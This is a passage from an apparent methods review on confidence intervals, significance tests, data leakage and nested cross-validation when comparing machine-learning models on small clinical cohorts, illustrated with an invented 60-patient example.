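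For accuracy in samples of 10 images, the Wilson interval had close to 95 percent coverage in the median combination. Coverage was 91 percent for the percentile bootstrap, which takes the middle 95 percent of the redrawn scores, and 88 percent for BCa, a more elaborate bootstrap that corrects for bias and skew. Above 25 images the differences were too small to matter. With 10 images, the typical interval was about 0.5 wide, so even a correct interval gave little information about the model.

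For AUC too, reliable coverage took far fewer images than a narrow interval. In the typical case, the percentile interval reached a coverage of 92.5 percent with about 25 images but was still wider than 0.05 with 1,000. Balanced accuracy needed about 50 images for the same coverage and about 1,000 for a width of 0.05. Across the classification metrics, a width of 0.1 typically took about 250 images. That is optimistic for a cohort like the invented one, since the Hanley-McNeil formula gives about 600 patients for the same width at an AUC of 0.80 and a prevalence of 20 percent.

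The percentile method was the most robust overall, although BCa had better coverage for AUC and F1 in small samples. The basic bootstrap, which mirrors the redrawn scores around the observed one, was usually the worst. For example, if a model's average precision is 0.60 and the middle 95 percent of the redrawn scores runs from 0.50 to 0.80, the percentile interval is that same range and the basic interval is 0.40 to 0.70.

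Average precision was the exception when André and colleagues averaged it over classes. The percentile and BCa intervals needed unusually large samples to approach 95 percent coverage, and the basic bootstrap did better, possibly because average precision tends to be too high in small samples and its mirroring shifts the interval down. This explanation is incomplete, because the problem did not appear when they pooled the classes before calculating the metric. Researchers who report average precision on a few dozen patients should therefore be cautious about its interval as well as its value.

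### Why averages over classes need more patients

Several of the 12 tasks had more than two classes, and there are two common ways to combine the results into one number. A macro average is the mean of the metric across classes, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. A micro average pools all the decisions before calculating the metric, so each patient counts equally. Accuracy is micro-averaged recall, and balanced accuracy is macro-averaged recall.

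Confidence intervals for accuracy reached about 94 percent coverage with roughly 50 images, while those for balanced accuracy needed about three times as many. André and colleagues also found lower coverage for the macro versions of AUC, F1 and average precision than for the micro versions at every sample size from 10 to 250. Interval widths did not differ consistently between the two, so a macro interval can be as narrow as a micro interval but miss the true value more often.

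The smallest class can contribute most of the variance in macro recall. Suppose 60 patients fall into classes of 40, 14 and 6, and a model has a true recall of 0.75 in each. One patient in the smallest class changes the macro recall by 0.056 but the micro recall by only 0.017. The standard error is 0.074 for the macro recall and 0.056 for the micro recall, and the six patients in the smallest class account for 63 percent of the macro variance. André and colleagues attribute the difference to pooling, which gives $n \times d$ decisions for $n$ patients and $d$ classes. The gain must be smaller than $n \times d$ independent decisions would give, because the $d$ decisions about one patient depend on each other.

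The worst failures came from imbalanced data. One task was to find melanomas among 6,541 skin images, of which 117 (1.8 percent) were positive. Six models had an accuracy of 0.98 on this task, and in samples of 50 images the percentile interval contained their true accuracy only 57 to 59 percent of the time.

These figures match what would happen if the models classified every image as negative. A sample of 50 contains no melanoma 41 percent of the time. The model then gets all 50 right, every redrawn sample also gives an accuracy of 1, and the interval shrinks to a single point that excludes the true value of 0.98. The Wilson interval for 50 correct out of 50 is 0.93 to 1, which includes 0.98.

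The intervals for balanced accuracy were even less reliable. For 13 of the 19 models on the melanoma task, coverage was between 8 and 50 percent, because a sample of 50 contained only about one positive case on average.

The populations in this study were smoothed versions of real results, and changing the smoothing method did not change the conclusions. For the rarest classes, though, the true value depends partly on the smoothing. In one task on images of the digestive tract, for example, one class had two images. The simulations also assumed independent images and one finished model, so they don't test intervals calculated from cross-validation folds.

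### Recall and F1 when positives are rare

Anglin simulated proportions directly, with 10 to 250 positives and true recalls from 0.5 to 0.95. Wald intervals and percentile bootstrap intervals were the least accurate, sometimes with coverage far below 95 percent. Differences in study design explain much of the apparent conflict with the percentile method's good results on medical images. Anglin measured sample size by the number of positives and included very high recalls, while André and colleagues counted all images and summarised the typical case, though melanoma was among the cases where the method failed.

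The invented cohort has 12 positives, so the coverage of intervals for recall can be calculated exactly. If a model's true recall is 0.90, it finds all 12 positives in 28 percent of such cohorts. In those cohorts, the Wald and percentile bootstrap intervals both run from 1 to 1, which excludes the true recall.

| True recall, 12 positives | Wald | Percentile bootstrap | Wilson | Bootstrap with one invented success and one invented failure |
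|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 71 percent | 71 percent | 97 percent | 97 percent |
| 0.95 | 46 percent | 46 percent | 98 percent | 98 percent |

The last column uses Anglin's pseudo-count bootstrap. If the model finds all 12 positives, the method resamples 14 patients from a list of 13 found and one missed, which gives an interval from 0.79 to 1. Without the invented miss, every resample would have a recall of 1, as if 12 patients were enough to prove the model perfect. The invented miss matters more for better models, so the plain bootstrap is least trustworthy for the high recalls that papers are most likely to highlight.

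F1 needs the same safeguard. If a model for a rarer condition finds all 3 positives among 60 patients with no false alarms, its F1 is 1. Every redrawn sample then also has an F1 of 1, except for the roughly 5 percent that contain no positive patients, where F1 is undefined. Anglin left those samples out of the calculation, which again produces an interval from 1 to 1.

Adding one invented patient to each cell of the confusion matrix gives 4 true positives, 1 false negative, 1 false positive and 58 true negatives. F1 falls to 0.80, and the bootstrap interval runs from about 0.35 to 1, which is a reasonable range for a sample with three real positives. However, F1 now depends on three invented patients as well as three real ones, so the interval's limits depend heavily on how many patients the researcher invents.

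When there are more positives, converting F1 into a proportion and applying the Wilson formula works well. For example, if 19 patients are not true negatives and Model A's true share of true positives among such patients is 9/19, the resulting interval for F1 has 96 percent coverage.

Repeated measurements, such as several recordings from one patient, need a further correction. Anglin compared two bootstraps on a similar problem, texts that share an author. The cluster bootstrap resamples whole authors, and the hierarchical bootstrap resamples authors and then texts within each author. The hierarchical bootstrap was more accurate when each author had written a moderate number of texts, but its intervals were too wide when each had written only a few.

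### How to build two equally good models

A confidence interval around one model's score doesn't settle whether another model is better. Measuring the Type I error rate of a significance test requires pairs of models with no true difference. Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (2026), built such pairs by damaging the training data equally for both models.

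In one simulation study, researchers drew a random sample of, say, 1,000 cases from a much larger data set and made two copies of it. In each copy, they independently shuffled the labels of the same share of cases, such as 10 percent, so that different cases received wrong labels. They then trained the same algorithm on both copies, using the same cross-validation splits, and tested both models on the original, correct labels. Neither copy has a systematic advantage, so the two models have the same expected performance, and any significant difference between them is a Type I error.

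Zeng and colleagues repeated this on up to 100 samples that shared no cases. They used four data sets: images of handwritten digits, brain scans for predicting a person's age, maps of forest cover, and networks of metabolic pathways. With sample sizes of 100 to 2,000, ten noise levels and three ways of tuning the models, they had 420 scenarios.

### Tests that treat the folds as independent

The paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test were the most common tests in the papers that Zeng and colleagues surveyed. The Wilcoxon test uses the ranks of the differences instead of their sizes, and both tests assume that the fold results are independent.

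After one run of ten-fold cross-validation, each test had about a 19 percent chance of wrongly identifying one model as better (a Type I error), almost four times the intended 5 percent. The Type I error rate was significantly too high in about 64 percent of the scenarios. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the cross-validation 30 times, the error rate rose to 77 percent and was too high in every scenario.

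The correlation between folds can explain numbers like these. Suppose any two of the 300 fold differences from thirty repeats have a correlation of 0.10, the value the corrected t-test assumes for ten folds. The true standard error is then 5.9 times the one in the ordinary t-test. The ordinary test therefore reports significance when the difference exceeds 0.33 true standard errors instead of 1.96, which happens about 74 percent of the time when the two models are equally good.

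The rate approaches 100 percent as the number of repeats grows. In any finite sample, one copy's wrong labels by chance do slightly more harm than the other's, which gives the other copy a small lead specific to that sample. More repeats measure this lead more precisely, and the t-test treats the added precision as evidence about the population.

Some researchers run the significance test on one value per test case instead of on fold averages. This makes the problem worse, because a model trained on an unrepresentative set of patients makes related errors on everyone in its test fold. Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches on the metabolic data. They also tried DeLong's test on pooled cross-validation predictions for the forest data, a two-class task.

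| Test and data | One ten-fold run | Thirty repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test or Wilcoxon test, all 420 scenarios | 19 percent | 77 percent |
| Paired t-test on fold averages, metabolic data | 24 percent | 81 percent |
| Paired t-test on single cases, metabolic data | 38 percent | 84 percent |
| Paired t-test on fold averages, forest data | 13 percent | 72 percent |
| DeLong's test, forest data | 21 percent | 77 percent |

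Bootstrapping the fold results doesn't solve the problem either. Zeng and colleagues redrew 1,000 values from the list of fold differences and ran an ordinary t-test on them. The error rate was again much too high, because redrawing from the same ten differences adds no information.

### Tests that allow for fold dependence

In the same 420 scenarios, the corrected t-test greatly reduced the error rate, but not always to 5 percent. The rate was still significantly above 5 percent in 19 percent of scenarios with five folds and in 44 percent with ten folds.

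The weak point of the corrected test is the correlation it assumes. If the true correlation in a repeated ten-fold design were 0.15 instead of 0.10, the corrected standard error would be about a fifth too small, and the test would declare a difference between equal models about 12 percent of the time. If the true correlation were lower, the test would miss real differences. Zeng and colleagues also built their simulated models in another way, and the corrected test's error rate stayed under control in those simulations. Whether the test is slightly too lenient therefore depends on the kind of data and models.

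Some papers also apply the correction wrongly, averaging the folds within each repeat and entering one number per repeat. Each repeat tests the entire cohort, so these averages are much more strongly correlated than the results of single folds, which makes the correction too small. With this mistake, the error rate in the simulations was high again.

Dietterich proposed another solution in 1998, the 5×2 test. Researchers split the cohort in half at random, train both models on each half and test them on the other half, and do this five times. Write $D_{Ar}$ and $D_{Br}$ for the differences between the models in the two halves of repeat $r$. The test statistic is

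$$t=\frac{D_{A1}}{\sqrt{\frac15\sum_{r=1}^{5}\frac{(D_{Ar}-D_{Br})^2}{2}}}$$

and researchers compare it with a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The denominator uses all ten differences, but the numerator uses only one.

The test controlled the Type I error rate in the simulations but lost much power. In the invented cohort, each difference would come from 30 test patients, 6 of them positive. If the standard error of the lead in AUC is 0.078 for the full 60 patients, it is about 0.11 for 30. To reach significance, the single lead in the numerator would have to exceed about 2.57 × 0.11, or 0.28, but Model A's AUC of 0.80 limits the lead to 0.20. A later version, the 5×2 F-test, uses all ten differences in the numerator as well as the denominator. Zeng and colleagues found that it had more power than the original and controlled the Type I error rate equally well.

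They also tested a counting method, the empirical test of differences. Its p-value is twice the share of folds in which the apparent loser won. With 300 folds, one model must therefore win more than 97.5 percent of them to reach p < 0.05. The error rate was safe, but no other valid test that they tried had less power. With two or three positives per fold, even a clearly better model would often lose at least 2.5 percent of the folds by chance.

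### The SHARP test, step by step

Bengio and Grandvalet's proof applies to ordinary cross-validation, in which all the fold scores depend on one another. Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem with SHARP (Split-HAlf RePeated), a design in which some of the scores are independent.

1. Split the cohort at random into two halves, A and B, with no patient in both.
2. Run K-fold cross-validation for both models inside half A, and average the differences between the models over the folds. Do the same inside half B. This gives two numbers, $D_A$ and $D_B$.
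3. Repeat the random split $J$ times, for example 60 times, which gives 60 pairs of numbers.
4. Use the pairs to estimate the variance $\sigma^2$ of one such number and the correlation $\rho$ between numbers from different splits.
5. Divide the average of all the numbers by its standard error, and compare the result with a normal distribution.

The two numbers in a pair are independent because they come from different patients. Their difference has twice the variance of either one, so half of $(D_A-D_B)^2$ estimates $\sigma^2$ without any assumption about the correlation. If B leads A by 0.10 in AUC in one half and trails by 0.02 in the other, the estimate is 0.12²/2, or 0.0072.

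Numbers from different splits are correlated, because two random halves of the same cohort share about half their patients on average. The variance of the overall average $\bar D$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D)=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{2J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

If $\sigma^2$ were 0.0072 and $\rho$ were 0.5, the variance would be at least 0.0036 for any number of splits, and the standard error at least 0.06. An average lead of 0.04 would then be at most two-thirds of a standard error, so more splits would not make it significant.

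SHARP finds the variance and correlation that together make the observed numbers most likely, instead of averaging squared differences. It assumes that the numbers follow a bell curve and that the true difference is zero. Zeng and colleagues tried several ways of doing this and kept the one that best controlled Type I errors.

To measure power, they shuffled labels in only one of the two copies, so the model trained on clean data should be better. SHARP with five folds detected the difference more often than any other valid test. Its power was on average 27.8 percentage points higher than that of the 5×2 t-test. Compared with the corrected t-test, its power was slightly higher in one simulation design and similar in the other.

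Its 95 percent intervals for the difference also had about 96 percent coverage. For the corrected t-test with five folds, coverage averaged 95 percent but varied widely between scenarios. Tests that ignored fold dependence gave intervals that were much too narrow, and the 5×2 t-test gave intervals so wide that their coverage approached 100 percent.

Zeng and colleagues counted a test as failing in a scenario only if the lower end of the interval around its error rate was above 5 percent. With 100 samples, that takes at least 10 errors, so a test with a true error rate of 7 percent would usually pass. SHARP's success in nearly all the scenarios is therefore a little weaker as evidence of good control than it seems, because it rules out error rates far above 5 percent but not slightly above it.

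The larger drawback is that SHARP trains each model within half the cohort, which leaves at most 30 patients for training when the cohort has 60.

| Test on the invented cohort | Patients who train each model | Positives among them |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected t-test with five folds | 48 | 9 or 10 |
| 5×2 test | 30 | 6 |
| SHARP with five folds in each half | 24 | 4 or 5 |

A simple model may beat a complex one with 24 training patients and lose with 48. SHARP would then give a correct answer about the smaller training size, which isn't what the researchers or the hospital want to know. Ten folds would leave some test sets without positives, because each half has only 6. Zeng and colleagues had to leave out their samples of 100 digit images for a similar reason, because they had ten classes to spread over the folds of each half. They recommend SHARP as the default for a single data set and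 the corrected t-test when the sample is small. For 60 patients, that means the corrected t-test with five folds. Its possible error of a few percentage points is a smaller problem than halving the training data.

### Three brain-imaging data sets

Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues used three sets of brain scans in *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models* (2025). Two were clinical, unlike the data in the earlier scenarios, which contained no diagnosis. One of these had 222 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 222 healthy controls. The other had 391 people with autism and 458 without, and they drew 300 from each group. The third set came from a study of children's development, and the task was to tell boys from girls, with 500 of each.

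They built their pairs by altering a trained model instead of its data. In each training run they fitted a logistic regression, which gives every brain measurement a weight. They had already drawn one list of random numbers, one per measurement, which they added to the weights to make one model and subtracted from the original weights to make the other. The two models differ only because of this list, so neither has a better algorithm or better data.

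The study compared the two models' accuracies with a paired t-test for different numbers of cross-validation folds and repeats, running each setting 100 times. In the children's data, going from one repeat to ten raised the share of significant results by 49 percentage points on average. Going from two folds to fifty raised it by 7 points. The corrected t-test was more conservative, but the share of significant results was still highest when the numbers of folds and repeats were both large.

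The same pattern appeared when Jafrasteh and colleagues replaced the logistic regression with a small neural network, used two unrelated random lists instead of one list and its opposite, or replaced the t-test with a permutation test. It also appeared in artificial data with 10,000 cases. With 100,000 cases, the number of repeats mattered less, but more folds still tended to give lower p-values.

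They also tried two tests that pool the predictions from one cross-validation run, DeLong's test and McNemar's test. McNemar's test uses only the patients whom exactly one of the models classifies correctly. If $b$ patients are classified correctly only by B and $a$ only by A, the test statistic is $(b-a)^2/(a+b)$, and the difference is significant at the 5 percent level when the statistic exceeds 3.84.

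In the invented cohort, B classifies 53 patients correctly and A classifies 50, so $b-a$ is 3. McNemar's statistic is 9 divided by the number of patients whom only one model classifies correctly. That number is at least 3, so the statistic can't exceed 3, however the models' errors overlap. B's accuracy therefore can't be significantly higher under McNemar's test, and once the 60 predictions exist, no choice of folds or repeats changes that.

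The results of DeLong's and McNemar's tests depended less on the number of folds than those of the t-tests. Across all settings, the uncorrected t-test found a significant difference most often, followed by McNemar's test, the corrected t-test and DeLong's test. But with two folds and a larger random change to the weights, DeLong's and McNemar's tests were more sensitive than both t-tests, while the t-tests were the most sensitive with one run of fifty folds.

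Jafrasteh and colleagues then compared five ordinary classifiers on the same data, including logistic regression, random forests and a neural network. Excluding the weakest, the best and worst classifiers differed in accuracy by at most 6 percentage points in the children's data, 3 for autism and 2 for Alzheimer's disease. They applied four significance tests to each of the ten pairs under 25 combinations of folds and repeats, which gave 100 results per pair.

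McNemar's test found a difference in 44 percent of the settings on average, the uncorrected t-test in 37 percent, the corrected t-test in 33 percent and DeLong's test in 30 percent. No pair of classifiers differed significantly in all 100 test results. In the children's data, every pair differed significantly under at least one combination of test and number of folds. The true ranking is unknown, so these percentages are not error rates. But researchers could find a significant difference for almost any pair by choosing the test and the number of folds after seeing the results.

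### Why the two studies disagree about DeLong's test

DeLong's test was the most conservative of the four tests on the brain scans, but it was more error-prone than the paired t-test on the forest data. The two studies define equally good models differently.

In the brain-scan study, the random list stays the same across all folds and repeats of one experiment. The two models in each fold share the same training run, so an unlucky training set shifts both and its effect mostly cancels out of the comparison. This leaves a nearly constant gap between their weights, so the design comes close to meeting the assumption of DeLong's test that the two models are fixed.

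Zeng and colleagues created the opposite situation, in which two models differ only because they learned from different wrong labels. DeLong's test does not account for this variation from training, so it counts a chance difference between trained models as a real difference between methods.

In the brain-scan design, adding a random list of numbers to the weights will usually give a slightly better or worse model than subtracting it, even for future patients. The two models are equal only on average over all the lists the researchers might have drawn, so a significant result in one experiment may be a correct detection of a small real difference. The share of significant results in Jafrasteh and colleagues is therefore not a Type I error rate, and the low share for DeLong's test could reflect either good control of false positives or low power.

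The tests also compare different metrics. DeLong's test compares AUCs, while the other three tests in the brain-scan study compared accuracies. A change in the weights that raises every patient's score by about the same amount can move many patients across the threshold and change the accuracy, while leaving their order and the AUC almost unchanged. DeLong's test would then be unlikely to find a difference, because the AUCs are nearly equal.

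The definition in Zeng and colleagues suits a cross-validated table better, because the table compares learning procedures and chance variation in training is part of the uncertainty about them. Their result is a good reason to distrust DeLong's test on pooled cross-validation predictions, although it comes from one data set and one type of model. The objection doesn't apply when two finished models are tested on the same separate group of patients.

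### How far the results reach

The smallest sample in which Zeng and colleagues tested significance was 100, and the smallest in the brain-scan study was 444. Both studies used equal or nearly equal classes for their two-class tasks. None of these studies measured the Type I error rate of a test on 60 patients with 12 positives.

The two studies also covered few metrics. Zeng and colleagues measured accuracy for the digits and forest data, the share of variance explained for the age predictions, and squared error for the metabolic data. Jafrasteh and colleagues used accuracy. Both studies included AUC only through DeLong's test, and neither tested differences in precision, recall or F1, which fill most of the columns in a per-condition table.

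These metrics are likely to cause more problems than accuracy in small folds, where recall can take only a few values and precision can be undefined. If Models A and B find the same positives in every fold, all five differences in recall are zero, and the t statistic is zero divided by zero. Error rates simulated for accuracy in 100 or more cases are therefore not enough evidence that the corrected t-test is reliable for recall in a cohort with 12 positives.

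## Experiments that split real clinical data again

Researchers can also test small-cohort comparisons by repeating the whole analysis on an existing clinical data set with the patients divided differently and recording how much the results change. The right answer is rarely known, so most of these experiments measure how unstable a result is. A few start from a data set large enough to stand in for the whole population, so they can also measure how wrong a small study would have been.

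### One thousand splits of the same patients

Radiomics studies turn medical scans into many numerical features, such as the shape and texture of a tumour, and train a model on them. In *Radiomics machine learning study with a small sample size*, An, Park and colleagues (2021) used brain scans from one hospital to train models for two tasks. The easier task was distinguishing glioblastoma, a tumour that starts in the brain, from a metastasis that spread there from another organ. The harder task was distinguishing low-grade from high-grade meningiomas, which are tumours of the membranes around the brain.

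They made a half-size copy of each data set, then randomly split each of the four data sets 1,000 times, with 70 percent of patients for training and 30 percent for testing. Each time they tuned a simple linear model on the training patients and measured its AUC on the test patients.

| Task | Patients | Test patients per split | Mean test AUC | Standard deviation across splits | Standard deviation expected from test size |
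|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma or metastasis | 167 | about 50 | 0.928 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| The same, half the patients | about 83 | about 25 | 0.879 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| Meningioma grade | 258 | about 78 | 0.799 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| The same, half the patients | 129 | about 39 | 0.697 | 0.073 | 0.077 |

The last column is the Hanley-McNeil standard error multiplied by √0.7, because drawing 30 percent of a fixed group as test patients reduces the variance by 30 percent. The expected and observed values agree closely, so the number of test patients alone can explain nearly all of the instability. The factor doesn't apply to patients from outside the group, so the spread across splits is about 16 percent smaller than the real uncertainty of a single test result.

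A single split could mislead in either direction. In one split of the meningioma data, the AUC was 0.882 in cross-validation on the training patients and 0.667 on the test patients. In another, the AUCs were 0.709 and 0.911. Depending on which of these splits a paper used, it would describe a model that failed its test or an excellent one.

An and colleagues then took the ten meningioma splits with the most over-optimistic cross-validation and tried other ways of estimating performance from the training patients. The median gap between the estimate and the test AUC was 0.184 with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, 0.187 with ten repeats of it and 0.134 with a bootstrap. This is a harsh test of the methods, because the splits were chosen for their large gaps. If the hard patients happen to land in the test set, no calculation on the training patients can reveal it.

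When a split happens to put the hard patients in the test set, the training score also looks better, since those patients are missing from the training set. *Classification performance bias between training and test sets*, an analysis of a limited mammography data set, found that splits with better training results had worse test results for its regression models. The test AUC of one model ranged from 0.59 to 0.73 across splits, and representative estimates required at least 500 cases.

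Some clinical papers now report such a check on their own model. *Classification of recurrence status after surgical treatment of chronic subdural hemorrhage*, which studied bleeding around the brain that returns after surgery, repeated its data split 20 times with fixed settings. The test AUC ranged from 0.640 to 0.804, with a mean of 0.707, compared with 0.688 on the original split. A competing model with an AUC of 0.75 on a single split would fall well within that range.

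### Rankings under repeated splits

The ranking of two models tested on the same splits can be more stable than either model's score. *Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment from Routinely Collected Physical, Functional and Psychosocial Measures* compared several models over 100 random splits. The AUC of its random forest ranged from 0.663 to 0.746, but the random forest beat LASSO, a simple regression method, in 94 splits. The lead averaged 0.020, with a standard deviation of 0.013.

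This lead also remains significant under the corrected t-test. With 30 percent of the patients in each test set, the corrected standard error is 0.0086 and $t$ is about 2.3. The data set was evidently much larger than a few dozen patients, because the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a spread as small as the study's (0.017 for the random forest) only with several hundred test patients.

*AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* reached a similar conclusion from much noisier data. Over 200 random splits, a simple points score had a mean AUC of 0.86 (standard deviation 0.10), and a logistic model had a mean of 0.82 (standard deviation 0.13). A paired t-test across the splits gave a p-value of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the paper described the points score as consistently better.

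That p-value comes from treating 200 overlapping splits as independent experiments. It corresponds to a $t$ of about 6.5, so the average lead was a little under half the standard deviation of the leads. If each split tested 20 to 30 percent of the patients, correcting for the overlap lowers $t$ to between 0.7 and 0.9, which is far from significant. If the leads followed a bell curve, the points score would have won about two-thirds of the splits. It may still be the better choice because it is simpler, but the splits don't show that it separates patients better.

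The top of the ranking becomes even less reliable with more candidates. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared 96 model configurations on E-DAIC, a set of recorded interviews used to detect depression. The best configuration in cross-validation ranked 20th on the official test set, and the best on the test set had ranked 41st in cross-validation. No configuration was in the top three of both rankings.

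The audit also used the bootstrap to resample the test participants. The winning configuration had a 32 percent probability of being first, and its rank varied from about 1st to 19th. The training and test participants differ systematically in this benchmark, so chance doesn't explain all of the disagreement between the two rankings. The bootstrap result doesn't depend on that difference, because it compares configurations only on the test participants.

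### Smaller studies report higher accuracy

Published results from small studies tend to be too optimistic, although random instability alone should make them too pessimistic just as often. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (2019), collected 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people, with a median of 80 participants. Reported accuracy tended to fall as sample size grew, although more training data should have raised it. The correlation between reported accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70, so sample size accounted for about half of the variance in accuracy.

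*Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* found the same tendency in studies of brain scans, with a correlation of −0.41 for established schizophrenia and −0.59 for first episodes of psychosis, after leaving out one outlier.

Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, looked for the cause using brain scans of 934 people with depression and 934 without. A model trained and tested on the full data set had an accuracy of 61 percent. They imitated small studies by drawing 1,000 random samples of each size. In separate experiments, they made only the training set small, with 300 people for testing, or only the test set small, with more than 1,200 people for training. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy in each experiment.

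| | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Whole study small (leave-one-out cross-validation) | 10 to 95 percent | 35 to 81 percent |
| Only the training set small | 32 to 69 percent | 51 to 70 percent |
| Only the test set small | 35 to 95 percent | 51 to 79 percent |

Small training sets often produced poor models but never impressive scores, which came from small test sets. When tested on 20 people, the model had a 30 percent chance of reaching at least 70 percent accuracy. For 20 people and a true accuracy of 61 percent, the binomial formula predicts a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, close to the 10 that Flint and colleagues observed. In whole-study samples of 20, the standard deviation was 15 points, because the model also varied with its few training patients.

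The misestimates were about equally likely to be too high or too low, and Flint and colleagues suggest that selective publication explains why published scores are high. A competition on the same scans supports this view. Forty-nine teams built models for depression that scored between 60 and 65 percent on a large independent test set, while many smaller studies had reported 80 percent or more. *From multivariate methods to an AI ecosystem* cites a similar result from the UK Biobank, a large health study, in which models for several targets were only 50 to 60 percent accurate on more than 3,400 brain scans.

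Selective publication is probably only part of the explanation. Small studies may recruit patients who are more alike and so easier to classify. Some analyses also have errors that raise the score on average, most of all in small samples. One such error lets information about the test patients reach the model during training.

### One patient on both sides of a split

Clinical data sets often hold several recordings of each patient. Suppose each of the 60 patients in the invented cohort had five recordings, and researchers split the 300 recordings at random into five folds. The chance that all five of a patient's recordings land in the same fold is about one in 600. Almost every test recording would therefore have another recording of the same patient in the training data, and a model could score well just by recognising patients.

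Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger (2026), in *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data*, measured the effect in 72 people who had undergone knee ligament surgery. Each person performed several side hops, 623 in all, while cameras and force plates recorded the movement. The task was to tell the 36 people with a high fear of reinjury from the 36 with a low one. The researchers tested ten classifiers, first with hops randomly assigned to ten folds, then with all of one person's hops held out at a time. The table shows the accuracy of five of the classifiers.

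| Classifier | Hops assigned at random | One person held out at a time |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Extra trees | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Light gradient boosting | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The inflation differs greatly between classifiers, so it distorts the comparison as well as the scores. The k-nearest neighbours method classifies a hop by finding the most similar hops in the training data, which are often by the same person and so have the same label. Extra trees, which average many decision trees, can also memorise individual people. Logistic regression is much less able to do this because it gives each of the ten features a single weight. Extra trees led logistic regression by 0.21 with random folds and by 0.02 when whole people were held out.

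The remaining differences are too small to rank the classifiers. A classifier's accuracy varied from person to person with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so with 72 people the standard error of its mean is about 0.04. The mean accuracies of the best and worst of the ten classifiers differed by only 0.06. Karbalaie and colleagues also ranked the classifiers separately for each person. The average ranks ranged from 5.2 to 6.1, compared with the 5.5 expected if all ten were equally good.

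Leakage can also occur when the label changes within a person. In *Offline and simulated-online fNIRS decoding of ankle movements for prospective exo-ankle control*, Ahmad, Nazeer and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 healthy people with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures blood oxygen in the brain with light. The participants rested or moved an ankle up or down, and the researchers trained models to recognise the three states. An earlier version of their analysis assigned single observations to ten folds at random and reached 93.13 percent accuracy. Accuracy was 72.50 percent when they held out one person at a time.

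Observations taken a fraction of a second apart within one movement are almost identical, so the first analysis tested the model on near-copies of its training data. The stricter scheme removed these near-copies and also tested the model on a person it had never seen, which is a harder task. The 20.6-point gap therefore reflects both changes.

This kind of leakage also favours some models over others. In *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025) used three EEG data sets, with 74 people in total, to predict how hard people were working on a memory task. They compared splits that kept each continuous block of the task together with splits that did not. The choice changed one type of classifier's accuracy by up to 12.7 percent and another's by up to 30.4 percent. They also describe an earlier experiment by White and Power,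 who randomly reassigned the labels of half the blocks. Accuracy with ordinary folds did not fall, so the classifiers were recognising the blocks instead of the mental states.

Repeating a leaky cross-validation doesn't reveal the error. *Model validation in machine learning* points out that repeated splits by recording can agree closely and still measure the wrong thing, which is how well the model recognises people in its training data. Keeping all of a patient's recordings in the same fold prevents this, but not all studies do it. *Machine learning and deep learning applied to EEG and fNIRS*, a review of studies on diagnosing autism, found that several had split their data by sample.

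### Tuning and testing on the same folds

Researchers' choices can also leak information about test patients into a model. Suppose B's developers try 40 settings on the invented cohort, run five-fold cross-validation for each and report the best result. Assume that every setting has a true AUC of 0.80, and that the AUC estimates have a standard error of 0.081 and a correlation of 0.8 with one another across repeated cohorts. The best of the 40 scores would then average about 0.88. If A's developers tried only two such settings, their best score would average about 0.82. B would lead by an average of 0.06 with no real advantage, which is more than its lead of 0.04 in the results table.

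Vabalas and colleagues demonstrated this kind of inflation with data that contained no signal. They generated 50 random features for two equally large classes, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50 percent, and varied the sample size from 20 to 1,000. In one analysis, they used all the data to select the ten best features and tune the model before running ten-fold cross-validation. The resulting accuracy was well above 50 percent. The excess was largest in small samples but still visible with 1,000.

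Selecting the features on all the data caused most of the inflation in accuracy. When only feature selection used the test cases, accuracy was significantly above 50 percent at every sample size. When only tuning used them, this was true at 56 percent of the sample sizes for a flexible classifier and at 2 percent for logistic regression. In a further simulation with some real signal, the flawed analysis often produced 100 percent accuracy in samples smaller than 60.

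Nested cross-validation prevents this by running a second cross-validation inside the first. The example with the invented cohort uses five outer folds and 40 settings.

1. Hold out one outer fold of 12 patients.
2. Divide the other 48 patients into four inner folds. Train each of the 40 settings on three inner folds and test it on the fourth, until each inner fold has been the test set once.
3. Choose the setting with the best average score, retrain it on all 48 patients, and test it on the 12 who were held out.
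4. Repeat the process for the other four outer folds.

This requires training 805 models. The 12 outer patients are not used to choose the setting, so the search cannot fit chance patterns in their data. Feature selection and scaling must also use only the training patients of each fold. In the simulations without signal, nested cross-validation and a separate test set both gave accuracies close to 50 percent at nearly every sample size.

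The review *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* found that 26.4 percent of studies had more features than training samples, and only 7.11 percent used nested cross-validation. Researchers who do use it may still leave some steps outside it. Karbalaie and colleagues ranked their 624 features once, before any cross-validation, and kept the top ten for every scheme. They argue that fixing the features in advance avoids selection bias. If they used all 72 people for the ranking, however, this is the step that biased results the most in the simulations, and even the accuracies of 0.63 to 0.69 may be too high.

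Their comparison also gives little evidence about how much nesting matters. Nested and ordinary cross-validation differed by at most 0.02 when they held out whole people, but the ordinary version used default settings, so it had no tuning bias for nesting to remove.

Nested cross-validation has limits in a cohort of 60. Each inner model trains on 36 patients, about seven of them positive, so the choice of settings is largely a matter of chance. Nested cross-validation also corrects only for choices made within the outer training folds. If researchers run it for ten types of model and report the best one, they have again used the test patients to choose.

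### Conclusions that small cohorts can support

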